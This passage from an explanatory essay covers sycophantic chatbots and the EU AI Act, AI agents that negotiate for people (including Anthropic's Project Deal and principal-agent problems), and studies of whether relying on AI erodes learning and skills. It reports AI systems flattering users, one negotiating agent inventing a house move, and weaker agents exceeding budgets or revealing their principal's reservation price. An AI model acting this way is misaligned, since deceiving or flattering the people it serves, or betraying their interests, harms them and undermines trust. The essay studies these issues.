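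Developers could reduce sycophancy by relying less on users' immediate approval in training. Cheng and colleagues built a less sycophantic chatbot, which shows that the behaviour is not inevitable. But Anthropic's researchers found that even a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies did not reliably give low scores to replies that could disempower people. A company could ask users a month later whether the advice had served them well, but by then it might have lost them to a rival with a more flattering chatbot.

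The European Union has gone further and made some manipulation illegal. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the system's aim or only its effect. Another clause protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

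The council's openly partisan chatbot would be lawful under this rule, and should be. The chatbot that hides the accidents on nearby roads might count as deceptive, but a regulator would have to show that it led people to a different decision and did significant harm, which would be hard to prove for a comment on a traffic scheme. Flattery is even harder to ban under the rule, because a company can say that it was only trying to be pleasant. The rule concerns behaviour and decisions, so it probably doesn't cover a system that slightly shifts the beliefs of millions of people without leading any particular person to a specific action.

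## Letting AI negotiate

The AI agent settled the kitchen fitter's worktop contract without needing to change her mind about anything. She saw the terms only once they were final, and she has no easy way to find out whether she could have got better ones by phone. Bargaining is a good test of premise 3, that mediation shapes outcomes, because researchers can compare the prices of deals. It is also a hard case for premise 4, because people who delegate don't see the other deals their agent could have made.

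### Adviser, coach, delegate and mediator

AI can play four parts in a negotiation. An adviser would suggest that the fitter offer £180 a worktop, and she could send that offer, change it or ignore it. A coach would comment on the fitter's own draft offer before she sent it. A delegate would make the offer, answer the supplier and close the deal without asking her. A mediator would act for neither the fitter nor the supplier and look for terms that both could accept.

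Companies already sell AI agents that act on a customer's behalf. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) mentions Pine AI, which disputes customers' bills by phone, and a Google service that calls small businesses to ask about prices. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that Walmart uses agents from a firm called Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. Negotiating with each small supplier would cost a large company too much, so here too, without AI there would often be no negotiation.

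### The principal-agent problem

The principal-agent problem arises when an agent knows something that the person they act for (the principal) doesn't, or wants something different. An estate agent who earns 2 per cent on a house gains only £200 by holding out for another £10,000, so he may advise the seller to take the first decent offer, even though waiting would bring her another £9,800. Sellers protect themselves by offering a bonus for a high price, asking other agents for a valuation, or warning their friends about bad agents.

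These remedies work less well on a language model, which earns no commission and has no career to protect. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra compare the instructions a person gives an AI agent to an incomplete contract, because nobody can foresee every contingency. If the fitter asks only for the lowest price, her agent may accept Friday deliveries, whereas a human assistant who had worked with her for a month would know that she is always out fitting kitchens on Fridays.

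The fitter rents her agent from a third party, the company that trained it and can change it. The same company may also supply the worktop firm's agent, whereas a law firm would normally have to refuse to act for both sides. If the company also runs a marketplace and earns more when people buy more, it has much the same conflict of interest as the estate agent. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on AI agents, therefore expects much to depend on whether agents work within one platform or across several.

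Developers have mostly trained chatbots to help whoever is typing, but when an AI delegate bargains for someone, the messages it receives come from the other side. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* points out that tests of helpfulness count it as a success when an agent helps the person it is talking to. A loyal delegate has to keep its principal's secrets, hold her position under pressure and refuse requests she never authorised, without becoming so defensive that it refuses her own. Her most valuable secret is usually the worst price she would accept. An agent can easily reveal it, because "she can't go above £200" sounds like a good argument for a discount, but it tells the supplier what to charge. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents protect this kind of secret.

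### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace the company set up in its San Francisco office in December 2025, where only AI agents could trade. Sixty-nine employees volunteered and got $100 each to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. One employee asked for an agent that acted like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system, and could not ask the employees for approval.

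Anthropic ran four markets in parallel with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants didn't learn which until they had completed a survey. In that market, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people met to hand over the goods.

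Because many items sold in more than one market, Anthropic could estimate how much the choice of model affected the results. For the same item, Opus sold for $2.68 more than Haiku on average and bought for $2.45 less. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. One broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them. These estimates could be somewhat too high, because Opus may have been better at finding promising deals.

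People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 11 of them ranked what they had bought and sold with Haiku higher.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Seventeen of the 28 participants preferred the Opus market, but the sample is too small to distinguish slight awareness from chance. A person may also sensibly prefer getting a book she wanted to getting a better price on a lamp. But the participants could compare results from all four markets, which ordinary customers like the fitter, who has only one contract, cannot do.

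The agents also made mistakes that the people they represented could have caught at a glance. One bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another made up a recent house move while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog.

The volunteers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The stakes were small, and hardly anyone had a reason to cheat a colleague. Anthropic also ran the study, and it stands to gain from the finding that a more expensive model gets better deals. Still, the participants were mostly pleased, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

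### What makes one agent better than another

Other studies have found that weaker agents lose money for the people they represent. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models bargain over real products, including cars and houses. It treated deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, as the fair baseline. Compared with that baseline, weaker models selling to DeepSeek-R1 got about 9.5 per cent less on average, and weaker models buying from it paid up to 2 per cent more.

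Weak agents also broke their instructions. The worst model went over its buyer's budget in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with less than 3 per cent for the better ones. Some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the shop price. Typically the seller asked how much the buyer could spend, the buyer's agent told it, and the seller then set that amount as its price. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's error rates are probably lower.

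Liang and Xu compared newer models with economic theory. In their simulation, a buyer who knows the demand for a product bargains over quantity and payment with a seller who doesn't. In theory, two perfectly rational parties would reach a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each makes the best offer it can given what it believes about the other, and revises those beliefs after every reply.

In 9,840 negotiations, the agents agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and secured 95.4 per cent of the greatest possible joint gain, before accounting for delay. But they took about three rounds on average, when theory predicts 1.25. If each extra round reduces the value of a deal by 10 per cent, a deal in the third round is worth 81 per cent of the same deal in the first. At the rates Liang and Xu used, delay removed between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible gain. They treat this as a stress test, since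 machines can exchange offers in seconds.

The cheapest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, and the most capable models never did. But the more capable model didn't always get the larger share, which qualifies the result of Project Deal. When models from the same company bargained with each other, the buyer's average share of the gain was 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's best model got only 27 per cent when it sold to other companies' best models, which a firm choosing its agent by general test scores would not have predicted.

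Patience mattered more than the choice of model. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's standard model of bargaining, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a gain. Let p be the fraction of its value that the gain keeps for the first proposer after each round of delay, and r the fraction it keeps for the other party. The first proposer's share is

(1 − r) / (1 − p × r).

If both fractions are 0.9, the first proposer gets 53 per cent. If the other party loses only 5 per cent by waiting (r = 0.95), the proposer's share falls to 34 per cent. Liang and Xu wrote these fractions into the agents' instructions. The fractions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the experiment was designed to produce. The fitter can't easily seem patient on the phone when a customer is waiting for a worktop, but she can tell her agent to bargain as if she were in no hurry.

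The supplier can do the same, and then neither side gains an advantage and the deal may take longer. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, analyse this kind of problem, in which each principal designs the agent that best serves their own interests, given what the others have designed, and everyone may end up worse off. They propose mediators that change each side's incentives.

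People also differ in how well they instruct an agent. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas and his co-authors asked participants to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Participants earned more if their agents got a bigger share, and they could rehearse as often as they liked. They found that results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17 per cent of the variation, although the agents were not told about them, and a numerical summary of the instructions' wording explained 63 per cent. Better models made little difference.

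In Project Deal, by contrast, the choice of model affected the results, and instructions to bargain hard had no clear effect. But Anthropic looked only at whether people had asked for aggressive tactics in a short interview, while participants in the car experiment wrote and rehearsed entire strategies. If both findings hold, people can lose both by having a cheaper agent and by being worse at instructing it. Some people may gain, though, because some gender and personality differences seen when people bargain with each other were reversed when agents bargained instead.

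### Keeping the last word

An obvious safeguard is to have people approve each move. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how much people lose by doing this. They had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three, using coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played one game with access to an adviser, one with a coach and one with a delegate, all based on the same Google model. Players could choose to do without the AI on any turn.

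In another game, 44 per cent of participants would want the adviser, 19 per cent the delegate and 15 per cent the coach, while the rest would want none of them. Yet groups with access to the delegate did best, securing about 62 per cent of the greatest possible gain, compared with 54 per cent for groups without AI. The adviser and the coach made no detectable difference.

According to the abstract, only the delegate significantly increased group gains, but that increase was no longer significant after correction for three comparisons (p rose from 0.033 to 0.10). The groups without AI also came from an earlier study. Players who made all their own offers in delegate games gained 21.6 per cent more than players in the groups without AI, which suggests that the delegates didn't exploit them. This difference wasn't significant either, and good bargainers may have been more likely to make their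 own offers.

The paper attributes the adviser's poor results to a "human filter". Players changed 29 per cent of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often making the trade smaller than larger. After hearing from the coach, they kept their first decision to accept or refuse an offer 96 per cent of the time. In earlier games without AI, players had favoured swaps that looked fair, such as one chip for one chip, and so missed potential gains.

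This explanation fits the data only partly. Players used AI for fewer of their offers in delegate games than in adviser games, and the accepted offers that AI had helped with were almost equally valuable in both. Most of the difference came from offers that people wrote themselves. These were better in delegate games, but we can't tell why from the study. When AI agents played one another in simulations, they secured about 60 per cent of the possible gain, no more than the mixed groups.

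Even if human review did lower the gains, it was the players' only means of control, and they had little need for it in this game. The researchers told every player exactly what each chip was worth, so nobody could end up with a chip they turned out not to want. The man with two identical snowboards hadn't told his agent about the first one, probably because it never occurred to him. People often find out what they want only when they see an offer, and they lose that chance when an agent closes the deal for them.

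The game also ended after nine turns, but the fitter may deal with the same supplier for ten years. A simple, even offer may cost her a little now and make the supplier more willing to help when she needs a worktop in a hurry. An agent can match her results without bargaining as she would. People and language models played a similar game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They did about equally well, but people proposed trades that looked fair, while the models made cautious concessions to one another.

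Review is worthwhile when the mistakes it catches would cost more than the gains it loses and the time it takes. If the fitter's agent places 100 orders a year and saves her an extra £20 on each when left alone, checking them all costs her £2,000, plus her time. Catching one £3,000 order for worktops she can't use would justify that. Checking only the large or unusual orders would be better still.

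### A mediator for a divided group

In principle, a mediator represents no party and so cannot betray one. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a group write their opinions on a disputed question, and the system drafts a statement that they might all endorse, then revises it in response to their criticism. *Choose Your Agent* cites this work as evidence that people can find an AI-mediated consensus clearer and less biased. It also cites a study in which AI moderation made a multi-party negotiation seem fairer and more efficient.

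The council could use such a system for the fitter's street. According to Enríquez and colleagues, citizens' assemblies need trained facilitators and usually have 50 to 200 members, whereas a language model can read thousands of comments for very little money. The residents would also keep more control than with a delegate, because they would see the statement and could reject it before anyone acted on it.

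But whoever drafts the compromise decides what is in it. Suppose 90 of 100 residents want a quieter street and ten depend on carers who arrive by car. A statement that praises quiet streets and promises to "consider access needs" might win wide approval without guaranteeing that the carers can still drive in. Enríquez and colleagues warn that language models' summaries often underrepresent minority views. The ten residents can object, but only if they realize that "access needs" refers to them.

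Enríquez and colleagues want AI to make it easier to find information and follow a debate, but not to shorten the work of weighing other people's views, because that work changes minds and builds respect. The Habermas Machine is a borderline case. Its users still have to state their views and respond to a draft, but they could agree on a text without ever arguing with one another, which may be good enough for a traffic scheme.

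### Settlements that someone has to defend

Knowing why an agent accepted a deal matters more when the principal is a union or a government. Suppose a hospital's agent and a nurses' union's agent compare thousands of possible packages and settle on a 3.4 per cent pay rise with a new shift pattern. The union's officers must then ask their members to vote for it. If the officers can't explain why they accepted this package rather than 2.5 per cent with the old shifts, the members can judge it only by its figures and the agent's track record.

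The reasons for a settlement's terms matter again after the vote, because no settlement covers everything. If prices rise by 7 per cent the following year, the two sides will argue over whether the 3.4 per cent was meant to keep up with prices or to pay for extra night shifts. People who negotiated the deal can say what each concession was for. Similarly, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets interpreters of an ambiguous treaty consult its preparatory work and the circumstances in which states concluded it.

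Two AI agents would leave a complete transcript of their negotiation, which most diplomats don't. But the reasons an agent gives for an offer may not be the real ones, just as a model's chain of thought may not show how it reached an answer. They also wouldn't be the government's reasons. A minister who gave up a fishing ground in return for a border guarantee knows what she traded and can defend it in parliament. If her agent made that trade among four hundred others, she might have to ask the agent why, and her successor might see little reason to honour the deal.

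Human negotiators aren't always open about their reasons either. They sometimes choose vague wording so that each side can describe the deal differently at home, and few union members could explain every clause they vote for. An AI adviser could improve on this by working out the consequences of each concession and explaining the package in plain language. People lose understanding of a deal mainly when they delegate the negotiation to an AI. A simple way to limit this loss is to check, before anyone signs, that a person on each side can say what that side gave up and what it got in return, without asking the agent.

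Companies don't have to explain most commercial contracts to an electorate. When Walmart's agent negotiates a price for shelf labels, an automatic check can reject any deal that would lose money. *Choose Your Agent* notes that language models have reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game about alliances between great powers, but the game's players don't have to justify their treaties to anyone either.

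### Bargaining instead of rules

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes the most ambitious case for delegates, arguing that they would let ordinary people settle matters they now have to leave to companies and the state. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and its neighbours could reach a private deal without regulation.

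Suppose that closing the fitter's street is worth £80 a day to the residents and costs drivers £60 a day. If the residents have a right to quiet, the drivers won't pay the £80 it would take to open the street. If the drivers have a right to pass, the residents can pay them something between £60 and £80 to stay away. The street ends up quiet in both cases, but the residents pay for it only in the second. In practice, nobody can bargain with several hundred drivers, so the council makes one rule for everyone.

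Krier thinks AI agents could do the bargaining at almost no cost. One of his examples is a scheme in his old London neighbourhood that kept cars out at certain times and annoyed taxi drivers and local merchants. With agents, a taxi could pay a small fee to cut through, the fitter's supplier could pay on the days he brings her worktops, and an emergency vehicle could pass free. Krier also imagines 10,000 people who live near a factory instantly forming a coalition and naming a single price for more pollution. The state would still define rights, enforce contracts and forbid dangers that no payment could make acceptable.

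Krier acknowledges that somebody must first decide who starts with which rights, and that people who are short of money may sell theirs cheaply. He would let existing law and democratic politics set the starting rights, and decide some community questions by equal votes instead of payments. So even with agents, the council would still have to make its hardest decision, which is whether quiet on this street should be for sale at all.

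Private information is an obstacle too, however quick and easy bargaining becomes. Suppose three households must all agree before a developer can build, and their true minimum prices are £1,000, £2,000 and £5,000. Krier proposes that households submit their minimums privately and all receive the same price if the deal goes through, so that no household gains by exaggerating. That works for the first two households, but the price must be at least £5,000 to satisfy the third. If the developer would pay £8,000 each, the third household can claim its minimum is £7,000 and get it. Qian and colleagues cite a proof that no system of decentralised bargaining with private information can guarantee both honesty and the best possible outcome. Krier suggests a tax on inflated claims, which would discourage exaggeration but probably not end it.

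One reader commented that some of the effort Krier wants to remove is useful because it shows how much people care. Employers already have this problem, since AI lets people send out hundreds of custom CVs. If objecting to a building takes no effort, a developer can't tell a family that would hate it from one whose agent objects to everything.

There is still little practical evidence. Obadia (2026) describes a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, based on the idea that AI is making bargaining much easier. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* announces an experiment in which people's agents will propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. Websites can also block agents. In response, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able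 to send an agent to use it for them.

### Basic agents, loyalty and vetoes

Krier's remedy for inequality is for the state or charities to provide a basic agent to everyone who can't afford one, as courts provide public defenders. Project Deal suggests that a tenant with a free agent would probably do better than one who never dared to ask for a lower rent, but might still overpay and think the deal fair if the landlord had a much better agent.

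Krier relies mainly on competition to keep agents honest. He expects people to abandon agents that don't serve them, as they would a bad broker. But customers have to recognise bad service, and the people Haiku represented mostly didn't. Competition would work better if someone measured the agents' performance. A consumer organisation could run the same negotiation several times with different agents, as Anthropic did, and publish the prices.

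A legal duty of loyalty would go further. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* cites legal and policy work in favour of making AI agents fiduciaries, like solicitors and trustees. A fiduciary must put the principal's interests first, keep her secrets and avoid conflicts of interest. In practice the duty would have to fall on the company that supplies the agent, and it could bar the company from steering the fitter towards suppliers who pay it commission. The duty wouldn't make a weak agent better at bargaining, and it would be hard to enforce without the same kind of testing, because a single bad deal looks much the same whether the cause was disloyalty, incompetence or a stubborn supplier.

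*Choose Your Agent* proposes a veto window, which would give people back some control over each deal. The agent reaches an agreement and explains it, and the deal goes through after a fixed time unless the principal stops it. The window protects the fitter only if she checks the deals, and studying every one would take up much of the time that delegation was meant to save. The supplier may also charge more for an agreement that only she can cancel. Nobody in the trading game had such a window, so its effect on the gains is unknown. For a year-long contract, though, a day's wait would do little harm to either side, and it would give the fitter a chance to notice that all the deliveries were on Fridays.

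## Whether people keep the skills they hand to AI

The kitchen fitter can see that Friday deliveries are a mistake because she has run her business for years. Her son has no such experience with fractions, which his AI tutor can divide instantly. Premise 4 is that people who rely on AI lose the ability, or the occasion, to check it. Search summaries and AI delegates clearly take away occasions to check. Researchers can test whether AI also erodes the ability by taking the AI away and seeing what its users can still do.

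### Better practice, less learning

People build most skills through effortful practice. When a boy works out three-quarters divided by a half, he has to remember the method, carry it out and notice if the answer looks wrong, and each step makes him more likely to manage next time. If a chatbot gives him the answer, his homework improves, but he skips the steps that would have taught him. His performance with the tool can therefore rise while his ability without it falls, and a parent who sees only the homework will think he is doing well.

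AI can also make effort more productive, for example by explaining why dividing by a half doubles a number. Contractor and Reyes (2026) model these two effects in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. In the model, a student splits her effort between researching and writing an essay, and both add to her knowledge. Using AI as a tutor helps her learn more from each hour of research. But if she has AI write the essay, her own work no longer improves what she hands in, so she does less research and less writing.

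In a simplified model, the amount someone learns is the time they spend working multiplied by how much they learn per minute. If AI explanations increase learning per minute by a quarter, a pupil who still works for 40 minutes learns as much as they would have in 50 minutes without them, while a pupil who stops after 20 minutes learns only as much as they would have in 25.

Worries about "deskilling" cover three outcomes: an experienced doctor may lose a skill, a student may never acquire it, or people may stop needing it, as most adults have stopped needing long division. Researchers have to test the same people before and after they use AI to show a loss, and compare learners with and without AI to show that students are failing to acquire a skill. Tests of ability can't show that a skill is no longer needed, because that depends on what happens when people do without it.

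### Taking the chatbot away

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes the best-known experiment. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI.

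Students with the plain chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, then scored 17 per cent worse on a test they took alone. Guardrails prevented this harm but did not detectably improve learning. Students with the guarded tutor solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did no better or worse on the test than students who had practised unaided. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI were too optimistic about what they had learned.

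Adults show a similar pattern within minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans for three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the answers ready. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more questions to work on alone.

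In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these questions, compared with 74 per cent for the others. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly during practice, and AI may have helped some weak participants avoid exclusion. The second experiment screened people with a test beforehand instead, and the scores were closer, at 71 and 77 per cent. In the reading experiment, they were 76 and 89 per cent.

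The three gaps were 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.2 SD would move a student in the middle of the class past about 8 per cent of her classmates. In the first and third experiments, people who had lost the AI also skipped clearly more questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. Nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

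Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in an experiment with 211 American undergraduates. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those who were allowed ordinary ChatGPT scored 0.28 SD higher on a test they then took without it. Some of them broke the rules during that test, which may explain about a fifth of the gain. Nobody broke the rules a week later, when the ChatGPT group was still 0.21 SD ahead and wrote essays that graders rated 0.24 SD higher. Neither later result quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

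The students in this experiment used AI differently from Liu's participants. In Liu's second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final questions, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints or clarification. Of the undergraduates who used AI, 61 per cent used it only to help with their own work, and just 9 per cent only had it do the work for them. This last group handed in better essays than the students without AI, but had no such advantage a week later. People in both studies chose how to use AI, so these comparisons don't prove that the way they used it caused the different results.

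The undergraduates also had better reasons to learn. They knew that an unaided test was coming and that their payment depended on how they did, whereas Liu's participants earned the same whatever they answered. Most of the undergraduates used the full 35 minutes, and those with AI worked about as long as those without. But in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 students, those with AI spent 5.9 minutes on one task, while those without it spent 11.4 minutes and remembered more afterwards. People may therefore learn more per minute with a chatbot and still end up knowing less if they use it to finish sooner.

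### Tutors that teach

Systems built for teaching have done better. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared a purpose-built physics tutor with lessons in which experienced instructors had students work actively through problems. Over two weeks, 194 Harvard undergraduates studied surface tension and fluid flow, using the tutor for one topic and attending an active lesson for the other. They learned more with the tutor, and in less time. That is impressive because active lessons are already a good way to teach. But the tests came immediately and covered only those two topics, so the study doesn't show what a semester with the tutor would do.

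In Nigeria, 800 secondary students (Vota, 2025) attended six weeks of after-school English classes in which teachers guided them through exercises with Microsoft Copilot. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the classes, run for the World Bank, which found a gain of 0.31 SD on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.23 SD in English alone. The comparison group didn't get extra classes, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching. The combined effect may still be the relevant measure for a school that can't afford more lessons without AI.

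Two trials from September 2026 also favour AI tutors. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British pupils revising for GCSE science exams scored 0.33 SD higher with a tutoring platform than with their usual revision. However, 31 per cent of the 929 pupils did not take the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group than out of the tutoring group, which could have biased the result in either direction.

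*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI with human tutors for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. Among 2,383 students who each had an hour of tutoring or another condition, the average gains from AI and human tutors were equivalent to within a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a fairly generous margin. An hour is also too short to show whether a student would keep coming back. But most families can't hire a tutor, so a machine nearly as good as one would be a large benefit.

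Contractor and Reyes put the average effect across 14 other studies at 0.19 standard deviations in AI's favour. Many of those studies tested specially designed systems, while pupils mostly use ordinary chatbots, so the average does not show that AI usually helps pupils learn.

### What the helpful designs have in common

The clearest difference is whether the system gives the answer away. Bastani's two chatbots used the same underlying model, and only the one that answered freely did harm. Some systems go further and don't help until the pupil has tried the problem. A pupil dividing three-quarters by a half, for example, must first write down his own answer. He then has to do some of the work himself, and if he has multiplied instead, the tutor can detect the mistake before explaining it.

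Good tutors also decide what comes next in a lesson. Kestin's system had built-in teaching guidance and structured lessons, and the *StudentBench* tutors planned each lesson before it began. Pupils with a plain chatbot have to decide what to ask, which is hardest for those who don't yet know what they have misunderstood.

A system can also reverse the usual roles, so that the person does the task and the AI comments. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 SD on most of the measures, an unusually large effect. According to the same paper, trials like these randomise which system people get, not how they think while using it. The better designs plausibly work by keeping people thinking, but the trials don't establish this. It is also unknown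 how much of Kestin's result came from the hints, the order of the lessons or the freedom to go at one's own pace.

Pupils can get around an AI tutor's guardrails by using another chatbot. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes a university's own AI tutor, acknowledges that students already have other ways to get generated text. Liu and colleagues doubt that guardrails can do much against such a strong temptation. The incentives in Contractor and Reyes' experiment suggest a remedy that needs no new software, which is to tell pupils that they will sit a test without AI. They then have a reason to ask for an explanation even when the answer is available.

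### Weaker evidence

Some of the most widely reported studies provide much weaker evidence about whether people keep their skills. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Those using ChatGPT showed the weakest connections between brain regions and had trouble quoting what they had just written. Only 18 returned for the session in which they switched conditions.

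The study supports the idea that people put in less effort when AI writes for them, but reduced effort during a task isn't evidence of brain damage. The experiment with programming students gives some support to the finding about memory. In that experiment, 85 per cent of students without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48 per cent of those with it. However, students who forget a line that a chatbot wrote may still be able to program.

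Surveys are even weaker evidence about cause. Michael Gerlich (2025) found that people who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking. AI may have weakened their thinking, or people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) asked knowledge workers about their use of generative AI, and many said they put less effort into critical thinking when they used it. These answers help show where people stop checking, but someone who puts less effort into a routine email may still be able to think carefully about a contract.

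The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, concluded in January 2026 that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently overshadow its benefits. Its report drew on interviews with pupils, parents and teachers in many countries and on a review of existing research. Such interviews can reveal problems that no experiment was designed to detect, and the worries of people who see children every day, but they can't measure how much less a child learns because of AI. Because of the review, anyone who cites both the report and Bastani's trial may be counting the same evidence twice.

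Records of what people do are more informative, though they don't come from experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and compared problems that pupils could easily hand to a chatbot with problems they couldn't. It links AI to shorter study time and less learning. This fits the pattern of pupils stopping early, and unlike the laboratory studies, it covers ordinary use over a long period.

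### Doctors and programmers

The main evidence that adults may lose skills they learned before AI arrived comes from four Polish clinics where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics began using an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but they switched it on only on some days. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the system arrived and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

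The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The doctors still found just as many advanced adenomas per patient as before. In their reply to letters about the study, the researchers describe it as a way to generate hypotheses and not as definitive.

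One of those letters cites an eye-tracking study that suggests a plausible way for AI to weaken doctors' skills. Doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was helping, as though they were waiting for it to mark something. But a Japanese study that followed doctors for three years reached the opposite conclusion. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about it, reports that across more than 4,700 matched cases, doctors' performance without AI did not decline, and those who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system. The team says in *Reply to Henry and East*, published in February 2026, that studies of the question differ too much for firm conclusions.

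Even if the Polish decline is real, AI might still be worth using. In 20 randomised trials, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by about 8 percentage points. If doctors gain 8 points with AI on and lose 6 with it off, patients benefit overall as long as AI is on in more than about 43 per cent of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues note that the doctors in the trials may already have lost some skill when they worked without AI, so the trials may overstate its benefit. In that case, the gain over the doctors' original level would be only about 2 points, and AI would have to be on in more than about 74 per cent of examinations for patients to benefit overall.

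The best evidence on programmers is about acquiring a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 experienced programmers complete two tasks using a code library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. The assisted group scored 17 percentage points lower (0.74 SD) on a quiz taken without AI, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. Anthropic, which supported the research, sells a popular coding assistant, so its commercial interest if anything makes the result more credible. However, the quiz came straight after the tasks, and the programmers had been told to work as fast as they could, which does not encourage learning.

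*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records suggested that AI was replacing their practice generally improved more slowly. This wasn't true of users on the rosters of elite contests that ban AI. Perhaps they used AI to learn because they expected to compete without it, or perhaps only people who used it that way qualified.

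Other adults have gained from AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI for a work task did no worse on follow-up questions without it, and those with less education did slightly better. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers wrote better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers didn't improve. Like the results for the Japanese doctors, this finding suggests that people learn more from AI when they already know enough to judge its suggestions.

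### Which losses matter

Losing mental arithmetic to the calculator did people little harm, because calculators are almost never wrong and nearly always available. In another letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that if AI reliably spots adenomas, doctors may focus less on spotting them and more on deciding which ones are dangerous. They call this skill reallocation, and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them.

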